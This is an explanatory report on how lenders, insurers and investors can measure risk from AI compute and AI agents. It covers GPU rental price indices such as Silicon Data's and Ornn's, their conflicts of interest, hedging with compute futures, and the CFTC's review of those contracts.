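# Third-party measurement and assurance of AI compute and agent risk for lenders, insurers and investors

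## What lenders, insurers and investors need to measure

Third-party measurement and assurance of artificial intelligence (AI) means producing figures and judgements about AI hardware and systems independently of the company seeking a loan, insurance or investment. The hardware provides compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, which sellers usually price by the chip-hour. The systems are AI agents, software that takes a goal in ordinary language, plans, and acts through other programs with little human supervision. Lenders finance the chips and the buildings that house them, insurers cover the businesses that use agents, and investors hold shares and debt in companies on both sides.

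Lenders, insurers and investors routinely put a price on possible losses, but for AI compute and agents they have unusually little evidence to work from. Rental prices for AI chips have a short public history, and the agents a company runs change from one year to the next.

### Who carries which exposure

A GPU cloud operator buys or leases GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, and rents them out. It borrows to buy the chips and repays the loan from the rent. The lender typically takes a claim on the chips and on any off-take contract, meaning a customer's long-term commitment to pay for the compute. The market value of the chips hardly matters if that customer pays for the full term, but if the customer stops paying, the lender's repayment depends on what the chips can still earn in rent or sell for.

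Most AI debt issued up to mid-2026 paid for buildings and facilities rather than the chips inside them, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026). That is likely to change. The Bank cites a JP Morgan estimate that AI chips may need more than $2 trillion of funding over the next five years.

An insurer becomes exposed to agent risk when a policyholder deploys an agent, which may damage the policyholder's own data, systems or reputation, or harm a customer who then sues. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of this risk already sits in cyber, professional and general liability policies that neither mention nor price it. Insurers call this silent coverage. The paper's lead author works for a company that certifies and insures agents, so the company has an interest in this conclusion. Even so, an insurer may have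 to pay for what an agent does under a liability policy written before agents existed.

Investors face a wider mix of risks. A shareholder in an AI developer owns what is left after everyone else has been paid, and so relies on earnings forecasts. According to the Bank of England, those forecasts are based on the assumptions that suppliers can deliver the infrastructure, capital stays available, and businesses adopt AI quickly. The Bank also warns about circular financing, in which a technology company invests in an AI company that then buys the technology company's products. Such revenue is weaker evidence of demand than revenue from an unconnected customer.

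An investor in a data centre depends more on the tenant. The *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes how data-centre developers borrow against long leases with creditworthy tenants. The debt's risk then depends on the quality of the lease and of any guarantee behind it. AI developers are often the tenants or the off-take customers, so trouble at one of them can hurt its shareholders, the data centre's owners and the chip lender at the same time.

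### Expected loss

For a loan, the standard calculation is:

*Expected loss = probability of default × share lost in a default × amount owed*

In an invented example, a lender makes a one-year loan of $100 million to a GPU cloud operator. The chance of default is 5%, and selling the chips would bring in $60 million, so a default would cost the lender 40% of what it is owed. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.40 × $100 million, or $2 million, and the lender must charge at least that on top of its other costs to break even. If the chips would sell for only $30 million, the expected loss for the same borrower rises to $3.5 million.

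The loan agreement fixes the amount owed, but rental income and resale value are harder to measure. Rental income largely determines whether the operator can pay, and resale value determines how much the lender gets back. The Bank of England finds the evidence on resale value mixed, because shortages and continuing demand for older chips point to long useful lives, while rapid innovation could shorten them. Citing the US Federal Reserve's November stability report, 樊 (2026) reports in *美联储重磅报告* that GPU makers frequently guarantee a residual value (the price a chip can be sold for at a given age) when GPUs serve as collateral. The guarantee helps the lender only as long as the chipmaker can pay, and a slump in the value of GPUs would hurt the chipmaker too.

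Defaults also tend to rise when resale values fall, because lower chip rents make it harder for the operator to pay and reduce what buyers will offer for the chips. Suppose a strong market and a weak one are equally likely. In the strong market, the chance of default is 2% and the lender loses 30% of the loan if the operator defaults. In the weak market, those figures are 8% and 70%. Multiplying the averages, 5% and 50%, gives an expected loss of $2.5 million on the $100 million loan. Calculating each market separately gives $0.6 million and $5.6 million, which average $3.1 million. A lender who multiplies the averages therefore undercharges for expected losses by about a fifth.

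For an insurance policy the formula is shorter:

*Expected loss = frequency of claims × average cost of a claim*

An insurer that expects two claims a year from every hundred policies, at $250,000 each, expects to pay $5,000 a year per policy. For house fires or car accidents, it can estimate both the frequency and the cost of claims from years of records. No such record exists for agents, and Trout and colleagues doubt that waiting for one will help. They estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so a claims history describes systems that customers have since replaced. The cost of a claim is also changing. Their examples range from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025 and 2026.

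The average also doesn't show whether losses will arrive together. Three providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their agents, account for over 80% of deployments, according to the same paper. A defect in one of those models could bring an insurer decades' worth of expected claims in a single week.

Bondholders can use the loan formula. Shareholders are owed no set amount, so they have no expected loss in this sense, but to forecast an AI developer's earnings they, like bondholders, need to estimate what compute will cost and whether agents will work well enough for businesses to keep paying for them.

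### The size of the exposure and the gaps in the data

The economist Federico Bandi estimated in July 2026 that the compute installed at the end of 2025 yields services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year, or 1.4% to 4.0% of US GDP. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), cites the figure in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). The top of the range is three times the bottom, even though these chips already exist. *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (Kutler, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate of $1.019 trillion in new spending in 2026 by the hyperscalers, the handful of technology companies that run the largest data centres.

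A growing share of the money is borrowed. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) cites Federal Reserve figures showing that debt issued for advanced computing reached $680 billion by October 2026, compared with about $130 billion in all of 2023. Private credit, meaning loans that funds and other nonbanks negotiate directly with borrowers, has also shifted toward AI. AI-related sectors accounted for 34% of private credit deals in 2025, up from an average of 17% over the previous five years, according to the FSB.

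Much of the commitment does not appear as debt. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, seven large technology companies had less than $1 trillion of debt on their balance sheets, but more than $2 trillion in guarantees and contract commitments and nearly $1 trillion in leases that had yet to begin. It also puts the exposure of the largest US banks to technology firms, data centre developers, financing vehicles and utilities at close to $1 trillion. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank of England's total for hyperscalers' debt and off-balance-sheet commitments as over $4 trillion. The two central banks' figures roughly agree, although they may not cover the same companies.

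The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve agree less on annual borrowing. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee put global AI-related debt issuance at around $450 billion by early September, according to The Tribune's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks*. A few more weeks of borrowing would explain little of the $230 billion gap between that figure and the Federal Reserve's. More likely, the two institutions define "AI-related" differently.

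Insurers have no comparable tally of silent coverage, which is by its nature uncounted. They have only loose proxies, such as growth in enterprise spending on frontier AI, which Trout and colleagues found was more than 300% in 2025.

Officials have acknowledged gaps in the data on financial exposures. The FSB said in May 2026 that private credit lacks a common definition and that authorities have little data on individual loans and funds. Its members could identify about $220 billion of bank credit lines to private credit funds, while commercial data suggested the true amount might be more than twice that. In July the Bank of England said that financial firms themselves may not know their full exposure to AI companies. Andrew Bailey, who heads both institutions, wrote to the G20's finance ministers in August. InfoCom's *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier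 AI μοντέλα* (2026) reports that he singled out the growing cross-investments between AI firms and hyperscalers as a factor that could deepen a market fall.

In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". According to 樊, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that large private credit deals make total outstanding debt hard to measure; the public part alone exceeds $1.1 trillion.

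These statements mostly concern who owes what to whom, but the inputs to the loan formula are no better documented. The CFTC understands that buyers and sellers of compute set most prices in opaque bilateral deals, and that prices vary dramatically by provider, region and contract. Ty Greenberg, a co-founder of the compliance firm Caffrey.AI whom Kutler quotes, points out that no rule requires anyone to report compute transactions, so there is no public dataset to build an index from.

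### Why the borrower's or policyholder's word is not enough

The borrower or policyholder often has the missing data. An operator knows what rent it collects, and a company that deploys an agent can count the agent's mistakes. Economists have three names for what goes wrong when a lender or insurer simply asks them for this data.

Information asymmetry means that one side of a deal knows more than the other. First Brands, a car-parts maker, and Tricolor, a car dealer and lender, both collapsed in late 2025. The FSB found that off-balance-sheet financing at some of the companies that failed in those months had made it hard for any single lender to work out how much those companies owed in total. Fraud seems to have played some part, and overly optimistic credit ratings may have too. An outside opinion was therefore available, but it may have made matters worse.

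Adverse selection means that an average price attracts the worst risks. Suppose careful companies cost an insurer $2,000 a year in claims on agent cover, and careless ones cost it $10,000. If the insurer cannot tell them apart and charges both $6,000, the careful companies decline and the insurer loses $4,000 on each careless one.

Moral hazard arises after the contract starts, when the protected party takes less care. A retailer might have an employee approve every large refund that its AI agent proposes, then stop these reviews to save wages once an insurer covers the losses.

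Honest answers to a questionnaire can also mislead. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while in a separate survey only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues see a disconnect between the two results. The gap between them doesn't measure anything, because the surveys had different questions and respondents, and "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature". Still, if four in five businesses lack a mature way of governing their agents, many probably don't know how often those agents fail and so can't report it on a questionnaire.

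### Index, rating, test, audit and certificate

Outside parties offer five main kinds of evidence, each supporting a different claim. People in the market sometimes mistakenly treat one kind as a substitute for another.

| Evidence | What it claims | Who relies on it | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | The market price of a defined good at a given time | Lenders and traders who value assets or settle contracts | Data subscribers, and exchanges that license the index |
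| Rating | An opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a particular debt | Bond buyers, lenders, and insurers whose regulators use ratings | The borrower |
| Test | How often or how badly a system failed under set conditions | Developers, companies that deploy the system, underwriters | The developer or deployer, sometimes the insurer |
| Audit | Whether the evidence supports a stated claim, within a stated scope | Shareholders, lenders, certifiers | The audited company |
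| Certificate | That a product or organisation met a named standard when assessed | Customers and insurers | The applicant |

An index describes a market and contains no information about any one borrower, so a lender can know the going rent for a GPU and still not know whether the GPU's operator has customers. An index's usefulness depends on how well its published price tracks real deals. In its guidance on cash-settled contracts, the CFTC likewise says that a contract loses much of its use for managing risk if the settlement price is not a reliable indicator of the commodity's value.

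A rating is an opinion about the future, so a single default does not prove it wrong. Some regulators tie the capital an insurer must hold to the ratings of its investments, which gives borrowers a reason to look for a lenient agency. The FSB notes that smaller, lesser-known agencies sometimes rate private loans, and that those ratings may serve to attract insurers.

Tests come closest to measuring the frequency term in the insurance formula. A performance evaluation estimates how often an agent fails in conditions like those of its normal work. Red teaming, a deliberate attempt to make the agent fail, is better suited to finding out how bad a failure can get. Its success rate does not indicate how often failures will occur in normal use, because ordinary customers are not attacking the system. Trout and colleagues propose using evaluation scores as a stand-in for the claims data that insurers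 lack. Either kind of test result applies only to the version tested, and may no longer hold once the agent's underlying model changes.

Audits and certificates are easy to confuse because a certificate is commonly based on an audit. The auditor examines evidence and reports a conclusion, which can include reservations. The certifier uses that conclusion to decide whether the company meets a standard, and the yes-or-no result tends to leave out the reservations. A company can meet every clause of a standard and still run an agent that fails often, if the standard requires documented procedures but sets no maximum failure rate. Accreditation does not fix this, because it is only another body's confirmation that the certifier is competent.

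None of the five is enough by itself to calculate an expected loss. An agency rating a loan backed by chips needs to forecast what GPUs will rent for, and would naturally start with a record of current rents.

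## GPU rental price indices: Silicon Data and Ornn

Silicon Data and Ornn, two young companies, publish GPU rental price indices that large exchanges want to use for futures. Silicon Data's index appears to be based mainly on the prices that GPU cloud operators advertise, and Ornn's on the prices that customers have paid. CME Group, which runs derivatives exchanges including the New York Mercantile Exchange, plans futures on Silicon Data's index, and Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, plans futures on Ornn's.

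A futures contract fixes a price now for a later month. These contracts would settle in cash, without delivery of any chips. If the index ends up below the agreed price, the buyer pays the seller the difference; if it ends up above, the seller pays the buyer. An error in the index would leave one side with money that should have gone to the other.

### How posted prices become an index

Operators rent out H100s singly or in blocks of eight, by the hour or for years, and with fast or slow links to other chips, so an hour on an H100 is not a uniform product. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper about a research assistant used by astronomers, compared on-demand hourly prices in September 2026. Specialist clouds charged about $2 to $3.50 per chip. Microsoft charged $6.98, and Amazon, which rented out H100s only in blocks of eight, charged $55.04 per block, or $6.88 per chip.

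Silicon Data launched its H100 index in May 2025 under the Bloomberg ticker SDH100RT. Silicon Data (2025) says it converts 3.5 million price points from rental platforms to a standard H100 configuration. The company filters out outliers and brief distortions, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide that favours Silicon Data over its competitors. Silicon Data publishes a value each US business day, with separate series for hyperscalers and for neoclouds, the specialist GPU cloud operators. CME's contracts would use the neocloud series, which covers only on-demand rentals.

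The guide describes the raw data as rental listings, but dxFeed, a partner that helped put the index on the financial data service Refinitiv, calls the data "transactional". The difference matters to lenders because an operator can advertise a price that nobody pays.

The description also leaves open how much each provider counts. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) sets out the full arithmetic for a rival index based on posted prices. It is a July 2026 draft that the London company's oversight body had not approved, but it shows the choices any such index involves:

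1. Every hour, CF Benchmarks collects on-demand prices from 15 named providers and marketplaces. It leaves out hyperscalers and long-term contracts.
2. It converts each price to dollars per hour for one H100 of the SXM type, the version built for large servers. It deletes duplicate listings and any price it last retrieved more than 24 hours ago.
3. It averages each provider's prices. It sets a provider aside if that average has moved by more than 33% since the last accepted figure, or if it lies more than 60% from the median provider.
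4. If fewer than five providers remain, it republishes the previous value.
5. Otherwise it averages all the remaining prices, with a cap of 25% on any one provider's weight. The excess weight goes to the other providers in proportion to their number of listings.

There is no adjustment for region. A provider that lists H100s in Texas and in Finland simply contributes two prices.

The cap can change the index substantially. Suppose a marketplace has 50 listings at $2.00, a second provider has 20 at $2.50, and three others have 10 each, at $2.60, $2.80 and $3.00. The plain average is $2.34. Cutting the marketplace's weight from 50% to 25% raises the index to $2.51, even though no price has changed. Because CF Benchmarks applies the cap only once, the second provider's weight also rises from 20% to 30%, above the 25% limit.

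*Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (2026) examines how missing quotes affect GPU price benchmarks. The study considered three kinds of price data but analysed only the daily history of one marketplace, Vast.ai. Much of the multi-provider data had no dates. The study also found no source for the true prices of offers missing from the data, so researchers can test how sensitive an index is to gaps but can't show that it was correct to begin with.

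### Ornn's completed trades

Ornn's Compute Price Index (OCPI) uses only "printed transactions", according to the ICE announcement in Markets Media's *ICE, Ornn to Offer GPU Compute Futures* (2026), so it excludes advertised prices that nobody pays. It has a separate series for each type of chip, so there is no need to convert a B200 price into an H100 price.

Completed trades pose a different problem because the mix of rentals changes. If Monday's customers mostly rent single chips from small hosts and Tuesday's rent large clusters with fast networking, the average price can jump without any operator raising its prices. The research firm SemiAnalysis tries to limit such jumps in its own hourly indices. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average that combines prices collected from clouds and marketplaces with surveys of contract prices, and is designed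 to resist changes in the mix.

| | Silicon Data | Ornn |
|---|---|---|
| Prices used | On-demand neocloud rents, apparently mostly listings | Completed spot rentals |
| Main chips | H100, A100, B200, AMD's MI300X | H100, H200, B200, RTX 5090 |
| Handling of differences | Converts to a standard configuration and filters outliers | Separate series for each chip |
| Likely weakness | Posted prices may lag or go unpaid | The mix of trades may change from day to day |

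Neither Silicon Data nor Ornn sees the contracts between the biggest buyers and sellers. Semafor reports that both rely on spot prices from smaller neoclouds such as Crusoe and Nscale, which tend to be more volatile than prices in the rest of the market. So even a perfect average of the available trades would reflect only the price of capacity that operators haven't committed to large customers.

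Some companies are pricing compute by measures other than the chip-hour. ICE plans a second contract on NativX's "energy-normalized COIL Index" (Trading Technologies, 2026). Relating rent to electricity use would help an operator whose profit depends on the gap between rental income and electricity costs, much as a power station's profit depends on the gap between electricity and fuel prices. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes how DataCanvas, in China, bills customers by a fixed amount of computation. One unit is 312 trillion operations a second, at a set numerical precision, for an hour. Such units allow comparison across chips, but a lender that holds H100s as collateral still needs to know what an H100 earns.

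### Who owns the index providers

Silicon Data was founded in 2024 and raised $4.7 million in a seed round led by two trading firms, DRW and Jump Trading Group, according to AIM Research's *Silicon Data's Pitch to Make AI Costs Predictable*. When CME Group (2026) announced its plans in May, DRW's founder, Don Wilson, said that the lack of a way to hedge had held back spending on data centres. He may well be right, but DRW could also trade contracts that settle on the index it helped to fund.

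Carmen Li, Silicon Data's chief executive, also represents Compute Exchange. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, she describes selling used GPUs that her company and its partners have refurbished. Higher reported rental prices would make those GPUs easier to sell.

Ornn has a similar conflict of interest. It runs an exchange that matches buyers and sellers of compute, and theCUBE describes a market-making strategy, in which a firm offers both to buy and to sell. If the index includes trades from Ornn's own exchange, Ornn may be a party to some of the trades behind the prices it reports. Praise for the index in the newsletter Innermost Loop is not independent, because the newsletter's writer helped create Ornn with support from 021T Capital. Ornn began in 2025 and had eight employees when Semafor profiled it. Axios' *Wall Street wants to trade AI compute like oil* reports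 a $33 million seed round and backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

An outside audit could test whether these interests affect the numbers, but CME and ICE did not mention one when they announced their contracts. Nodal Exchange (2026) plans futures on indices from a third provider, Compute Desk. It says these are the first compute indices to comply with the benchmark principles of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, and with the European Benchmarks Regulation (BMR). If so, Silicon Data and Ornn had not complied by September 2026. But a provider can declare its own compliance with the IOSCO principles. Compute Desk, which works from verified private transactions, also runs a settlement business for GPU compute.

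An auditor would also need to check changes to the method. If a provider recalculated past values after a change, the index's history would no longer match the figures a lender had used to model a borrower's income.

### Rental prices in 2025 and 2026

H100 rental prices fell in the first half of 2025. The Silicon Data index averaged $2.36 an hour in June, down from $3.06 some months earlier, according to AI CERTs. In August it stayed within a range of about 1.7%.

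Rents then began to rise, first on longer contracts. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the price of a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of 38%. These figures come from a survey of neoclouds and their customers. Silicon Data's on-demand H100 index rose by 10% between December and January and barely moved in March, according to the unofficial guide. An operator that watched only the on-demand index would have missed much of the rise in one-year contract prices.

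Rent for the newer B200 held flat while the H100's rose in January, then gained 24% in March on Silicon Data's index. daily.dev reports that spot rents for Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the B200, rose 48% between February and April. Around the time of the ICE announcement in May, Semafor reported that the B200's rent had doubled since February. That is hard to reconcile with Silicon Data's series, which stood at about $5.30 by mid-2026. A doubling to that level would imply a February rent of about $2.65, roughly what an H100 rented for, but the guide describes the B200 as persistently twice as expensive as the H100.

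### How far the indices disagree

The best comparison for the H100 is from late May 2026. Steve Hou, Silicon Data's head of research, posted a chart on which his company's index rose slowly to $2.64, while Ornn's shot up to about $3.20 and then fell back to $2.63. At its peak, Ornn's index must have been at least $0.56 higher than Silicon Data's, a gap of more than 20%.

Ornn's index was probably lower than Silicon Data's before the spike. Semafor reported that Ornn's index had risen 63% in a month. If that month ended near the $3.20 peak, the index started the month at a little under $2. Ornn's *The Financial Infrastructure for the AI Economy* also has an undated chart with H100 prices of $1.80 to $1.90.

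The guide attributes the spike to a narrow sample or to averaging that exaggerates outliers. That is possible, but this explanation also serves Silicon Data's interests. In a shortage, an operator may leave its advertised price unchanged because it has no chips left to rent, while the few customers who find capacity pay much more. An index of trades would then jump while an index of listings hardly moved. A record of how many chips were available at each price would help show which explanation is right.

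The difference between the indices could affect how much collateral a lender holds. Suppose a loan agreement required an operator to post more collateral whenever the H100 index fell 15% from its recent high. The operator would have had to post more under Ornn's index, which fell 18% from its peak, but not under Silicon Data's.

### The planned CME and ICE contracts

CME Group (2026) plans one contract for the H100 and one for the B200, each representing a month's rent of a single chip, or 730 hours on average. At an index value of $2.60 an hour, an H100 contract is worth $1,898. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* gives the smallest change in a contract's value as $7.30, or one cent an hour. CME would list a contract for each month up to three years ahead. It had aimed to launch the contracts on 5 October 2026, but Campbell reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls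 at the CFTC* that regulatory approval would not come in time.

ICE's contracts on Ornn's index would settle on the average of daily values, which traders call Asian-style settlement, according to daily.dev. This suits an operator that rents out chips by the hour, because its income also reflects something close to the month's average price. If the index stood at $2.60 for 29 days and jumped to $3.20 on the thirtieth, the average would be $2.62. A contract that settled on the last day alone would settle at $3.20, a price the operator had earned for only one day.

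Smaller venues have moved sooner. In July 2026 Kalshi, a regulated prediction market, launched weekly and monthly contracts on B200, H200 and A100 rents. The contracts settle on Ornn's index. Smalera (2026), in *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI's exposure may be different*, argues that the largest private AI companies signed long contracts years ago and so have little exposure to the spot price. That leaves neoclouds and smaller AI companies as the natural users of Kalshi's contracts. Semafor notes that even CoreWeave, whose co-founders used to run energy hedge funds, does not have a busy compute-trading desk.

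A contract three years out would also outlast the chip's time as a leading product. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) notes that a new generation arrives every 18 to 24 months, so the chip behind a 12-month contract could be obsolete by expiry. That concern is about delivering physical GPUs, which cash settlement avoids. But a 2029 contract would have a meaningful price only if providers still rent out H100s that year.

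### What a future rent implies

Lenders care about rents over the whole life of a loan, but an index gives only current rents. In April 2026 Silicon Data introduced a forward curve to cover later periods. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it shows the price of locking in capacity today for a given term and the future on-demand rents those prices imply.

Suppose a customer can rent an H100 for one year at $2.40 an hour, or for two years at $2.20. If the first year of the two-year contract is valued at $2.40, the second year must be valued at $2.00 for the average to be $2.20. The operator may have given a discount in return for a guaranteed customer, so the $2.00 is not necessarily a forecast that rents will fall to that level, though a lender might read it as one.

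Futures prices would need the same caution. A trader can buy a barrel of oil today, store it and deliver it later, which ties the futures price to today's price. Nobody can store an unused GPU-hour, so its futures price depends on the rent traders expect, plus or minus a premium for taking on the risk. Economists have studied this problem in electricity, which is also hard to store. *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing*, a July 2026 finance paper, cites a 2002 study of electricity forwards by Hendrik Bessembinder and Michael Lemmon. If most users of GPU futures are operators anxious to sell, they may accept a price below the rent they expect, and a lender who reads that price as a forecast will underestimate future rents.

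### A worked hedge

Suppose an operator has 1,000 GPUs with no customer contract for the next six months and plans to rent them out on demand. At 730 hours a month, that is 4.38 million chip-hours. To hedge against falling rents, the operator sells 1,000 CME contracts for each month, 6,000 in all.

Rents then fall, and the operator gets $0.50 an hour less than planned. The index settles $0.30 below the price at which the operator sold the futures.

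| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lost rent | 4.38 million × $0.50 | $2.19 million |
| Gain on the futures | 4.38 million × $0.30 | $1.31 million |
| Loss that remains | 4.38 million × $0.20 | $0.88 million |

The remaining $0.88 million comes from basis risk, the risk that a hedge moves differently from the price it should offset. The operator's chips may be in an unpopular region, or its customers may want fast networking that it doesn't have. The choice of index can matter as much as either. A gap of $0.56, like the one at Ornn's peak in May, comes to $2.45 million over 4.38 million chip-hours, more than all of the lost rent.

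The operator could sell more contracts. If its own rent always fell by $0.50 when the index fell by $0.30, then 10,000 contracts would cover the loss in full. But suppose the index rises by $0.30 and the operator's rent by only $0.10. It then loses $2.19 million on the 10,000 contracts and earns just $0.44 million in extra rent. The standard way to choose the number is to multiply the chip-hours by

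*Hedge ratio = correlation × (volatility of own rent ÷ volatility of index)*

where the correlation is between changes in the operator's rent and changes in the index. A hedge of that size removes a share of the variance equal to the correlation squared, so a correlation of 0.8 removes 64%. To estimate it, the operator needs a long record of its own rents beside the index, and Silicon Data's index has existed only since May 2025. That gives only about 18 monthly observations.

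Futures don't cover the income lost when chips sit idle. If the rent falls to $2.10 an hour from the $2.60 the operator had planned on, and half of the chips find no customers at that rent, the operator loses a further $4.6 million, more than twice what it lost from the fall in price. Falling demand tends to lower rents and leave chips idle at the same time.

A hedge can also drain cash in a rising market, because futures exchanges collect losses from traders daily. If the index rose by $0.60 soon after the sale, the operator would owe about $2.6 million straight away, while the higher rents would arrive over six months. A heavily indebted operator might struggle to pay, so its lender would want to know about the hedge and perhaps provide a credit line to cover the payments.

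Lenders also have reasons to want a hedge. Li told Semafor that financing is difficult because nobody knows how to measure the risk, and a bank may lend to a smaller operator if either of them can hedge against falling rents. The bank could require the operator to sell futures as a condition of the loan, or sell them itself. If the bank sold them, it would make money when rents fell, which is when loan losses tend to be highest. But the payment would depend on the index, whether or not the operator defaulted. If the operator failed because its largest customer left while rents elsewhere held up, the futures would pay the bank nothing.

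## The US regulator's review of compute futures

In early December 2026, no US exchange had approval to list futures on GPU rents. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, was still reviewing the two contracts that CME wants to settle on Silicon Data's indices, and trading before 2027 looked unlikely. The review also matters to lenders who don't plan to trade futures, because the CFTC has to judge how easily someone could rig the index behind each contract, and a lender should want to know that before writing the index into a loan agreement.

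### From the announcements to the delay

CME and Silicon Data announced their contracts on 12 May 2026. ICE and Ornn followed on 19 May, and Architect, a smaller derivatives exchange, on 28 May, according to a law firm's guide to the review, *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026). CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), a formal notice dated 11 August, set 5 October as the first day of trading, provided the CFTC had finished its review.

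A US exchange can list a new contract by certifying to the CFTC that the contract complies with the law or by asking the agency for approval. After certifying, the exchange can start trading the contract one business day later. An acting chairman of the CFTC said in a speech carried by Mondo Visione that the agency cannot halt such a contract without formal proceedings. If the exchange asks for approval instead, the CFTC has 45 days to decide and can take another 45 if the contract raises novel or complex issues.

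CME seems to have asked the CFTC to approve its compute futures. The CFTC extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues", according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). That date is 90 days after CME's notice.

Meanwhile, the CFTC had published a request for public comment on 21 August, with replies due by 20 October. That deadline was two weeks after CME's launch date, so the CFTC could hardly have approved the contracts on time without ignoring its own consultation. As Larsen and colleagues point out, the request proposes no new rules. Baker Botts, another law firm, expects some to follow, judging by the full title of its *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives* (2026).

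The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, wants a compute derivatives market. Markets Media's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing Compute Derivatives* (2026) quotes him saying America "cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute". The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already recommended improving the financial market for compute to help startups and academics get access to compute.

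*CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported that the CFTC had more than 100 responses by 29 October. In November the Financial Times reported that the CFTC would extend its review by at least another 60 days, which means until at least 8 January 2027 if counted from 9 November. According to 樊's account of the report, the CFTC declined to comment, but a person familiar with its thinking said it planned more meetings with the companies that compile the indices and did not want pressure from Wall Street to make it act before it was ready.

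Compute futures started trading in Europe first. On 3 December Compute Desk (2026) announced that futures on four of its GPU indices were trading on a venue whose operator is licensed by the Cypriot securities regulator. Only professional members can trade there. US lenders and operators do not yet have a large, liquid market in these contracts.

### What an exchange has to show

US law allows an exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Under the CFTC's guidance on this rule, the settlement price of a cash-settled contract must be reliable, acceptable, publicly available and timely. It must also come from an underlying market that is liquid enough and hard to manipulate.

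Silicon Data's daily index is timely, and anyone with a Bloomberg terminal can see it. Its acceptability depends on whether companies that buy and sell compute will use it in their own deals, and neither this index nor Ornn's has existed long enough to provide much evidence of that. Its reliability is more doubtful, given the gap between the two indices' H100 figures in May. Either one of the indices was well off the market price, or there was no single market price to measure.

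An index provider can improve its method, but it can't make the underlying market liquid. If one large operator can move the rents that customers pay, it can move even an index that averages those rents perfectly.

Once trading starts, the exchange must also be able to detect and prevent manipulation, which is difficult if it can't see the deals behind the index. It may need to limit how many contracts one trader can hold. For physical commodities, the CFTC usually caps a trader's position in the final month at a quarter of the supply available for delivery. Nobody publishes a count of the H100-hours available for rent in a given month, so the CFTC asks how an exchange should estimate that supply.

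### Why the CFTC has doubts

The CFTC's first concern is the private deals that it understands to carry most of the market's economic value. In its consultation, it asks whether a contract should be allowed to settle on a price calculated from data that the CFTC may be unable to observe or verify. It also asks whether anyone has audited or independently verified the transaction data, and with what result. The agency probably doesn't already have a convincing audit, since it is asking the public for one.

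An index provider can use advertised prices, which anyone can check, but these leave out the private contracts that matter most to large borrowers. If it uses those contracts instead, everyone else has to trust its account of them.

Units of compute may also not be interchangeable. The CFTC quotes a 1982 Supreme Court opinion on how grain futures developed in the nineteenth century. Exchanges fixed the quantity, the quality, and the time and place of delivery, so only price was left to negotiate. Compute has no accepted quality grades like those for grain.

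The CFTC also treats the wide variation in compute prices as a point against compute futures. In CME Group's May announcement, Silicon Data's Carmen Li cited the same variation as the reason customers need an index. Because prices vary so widely, the index may be far from the price any particular customer pays.

The CFTC's third worry is that a few suppliers may have enough power over prices to manipulate them. It says a supplier could do this by changing its advertised price, by moving chips onto or away from a marketplace whose trades are used to calculate the index, or by making or refusing deals while the index provider is collecting prices.

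Under the draft rules that CF Benchmarks wrote for its H100 index, a provider could profit from futures by raising its own advertised price. Suppose every provider charges $2.60 an hour, and one with a weight of 25%, the cap in those rules, raises its advertised price by 30%, to $3.38. The rules set a provider aside only after a move of more than 33%, so the new price counts, and the index rises by about $0.195. If the provider has already bought 2,000 monthly futures of CME's size, covering 1.46 million chip-hours, it gains about $285,000.

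Settling on a monthly average, as ICE plans to do, would make this harder. If the provider raised its price for only one day in 30, the gain would fall to about $9,500. To get the full gain, it would have to keep its price high all month, and would normally lose customers. But a provider that had already rented out all its chips would lose nothing, because it had none left to rent. An index of advertised prices is therefore most vulnerable during shortages.

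Futures could also change the prices they are based on. The CFTC asks whether operators would publish different rates, structure private deals differently or disclose less about spare capacity once money depended on the index. For example, an operator that had sold futures as a hedge would gain on them if the index fell, so it might advertise a low price but offer few chips at that price. This would make the index less accurate for lenders who use it only to value collateral.

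### What the industry asked for

Ornn recommends that the CFTC apply existing law to compute derivatives in a "principles-based manner", so that well-designed contracts could go ahead under the current protections against manipulation (Lai, 2026, *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*). This would suit an index provider, because broad principles leave it and its partner exchange more room to decide how many trades are enough for a reliable price.

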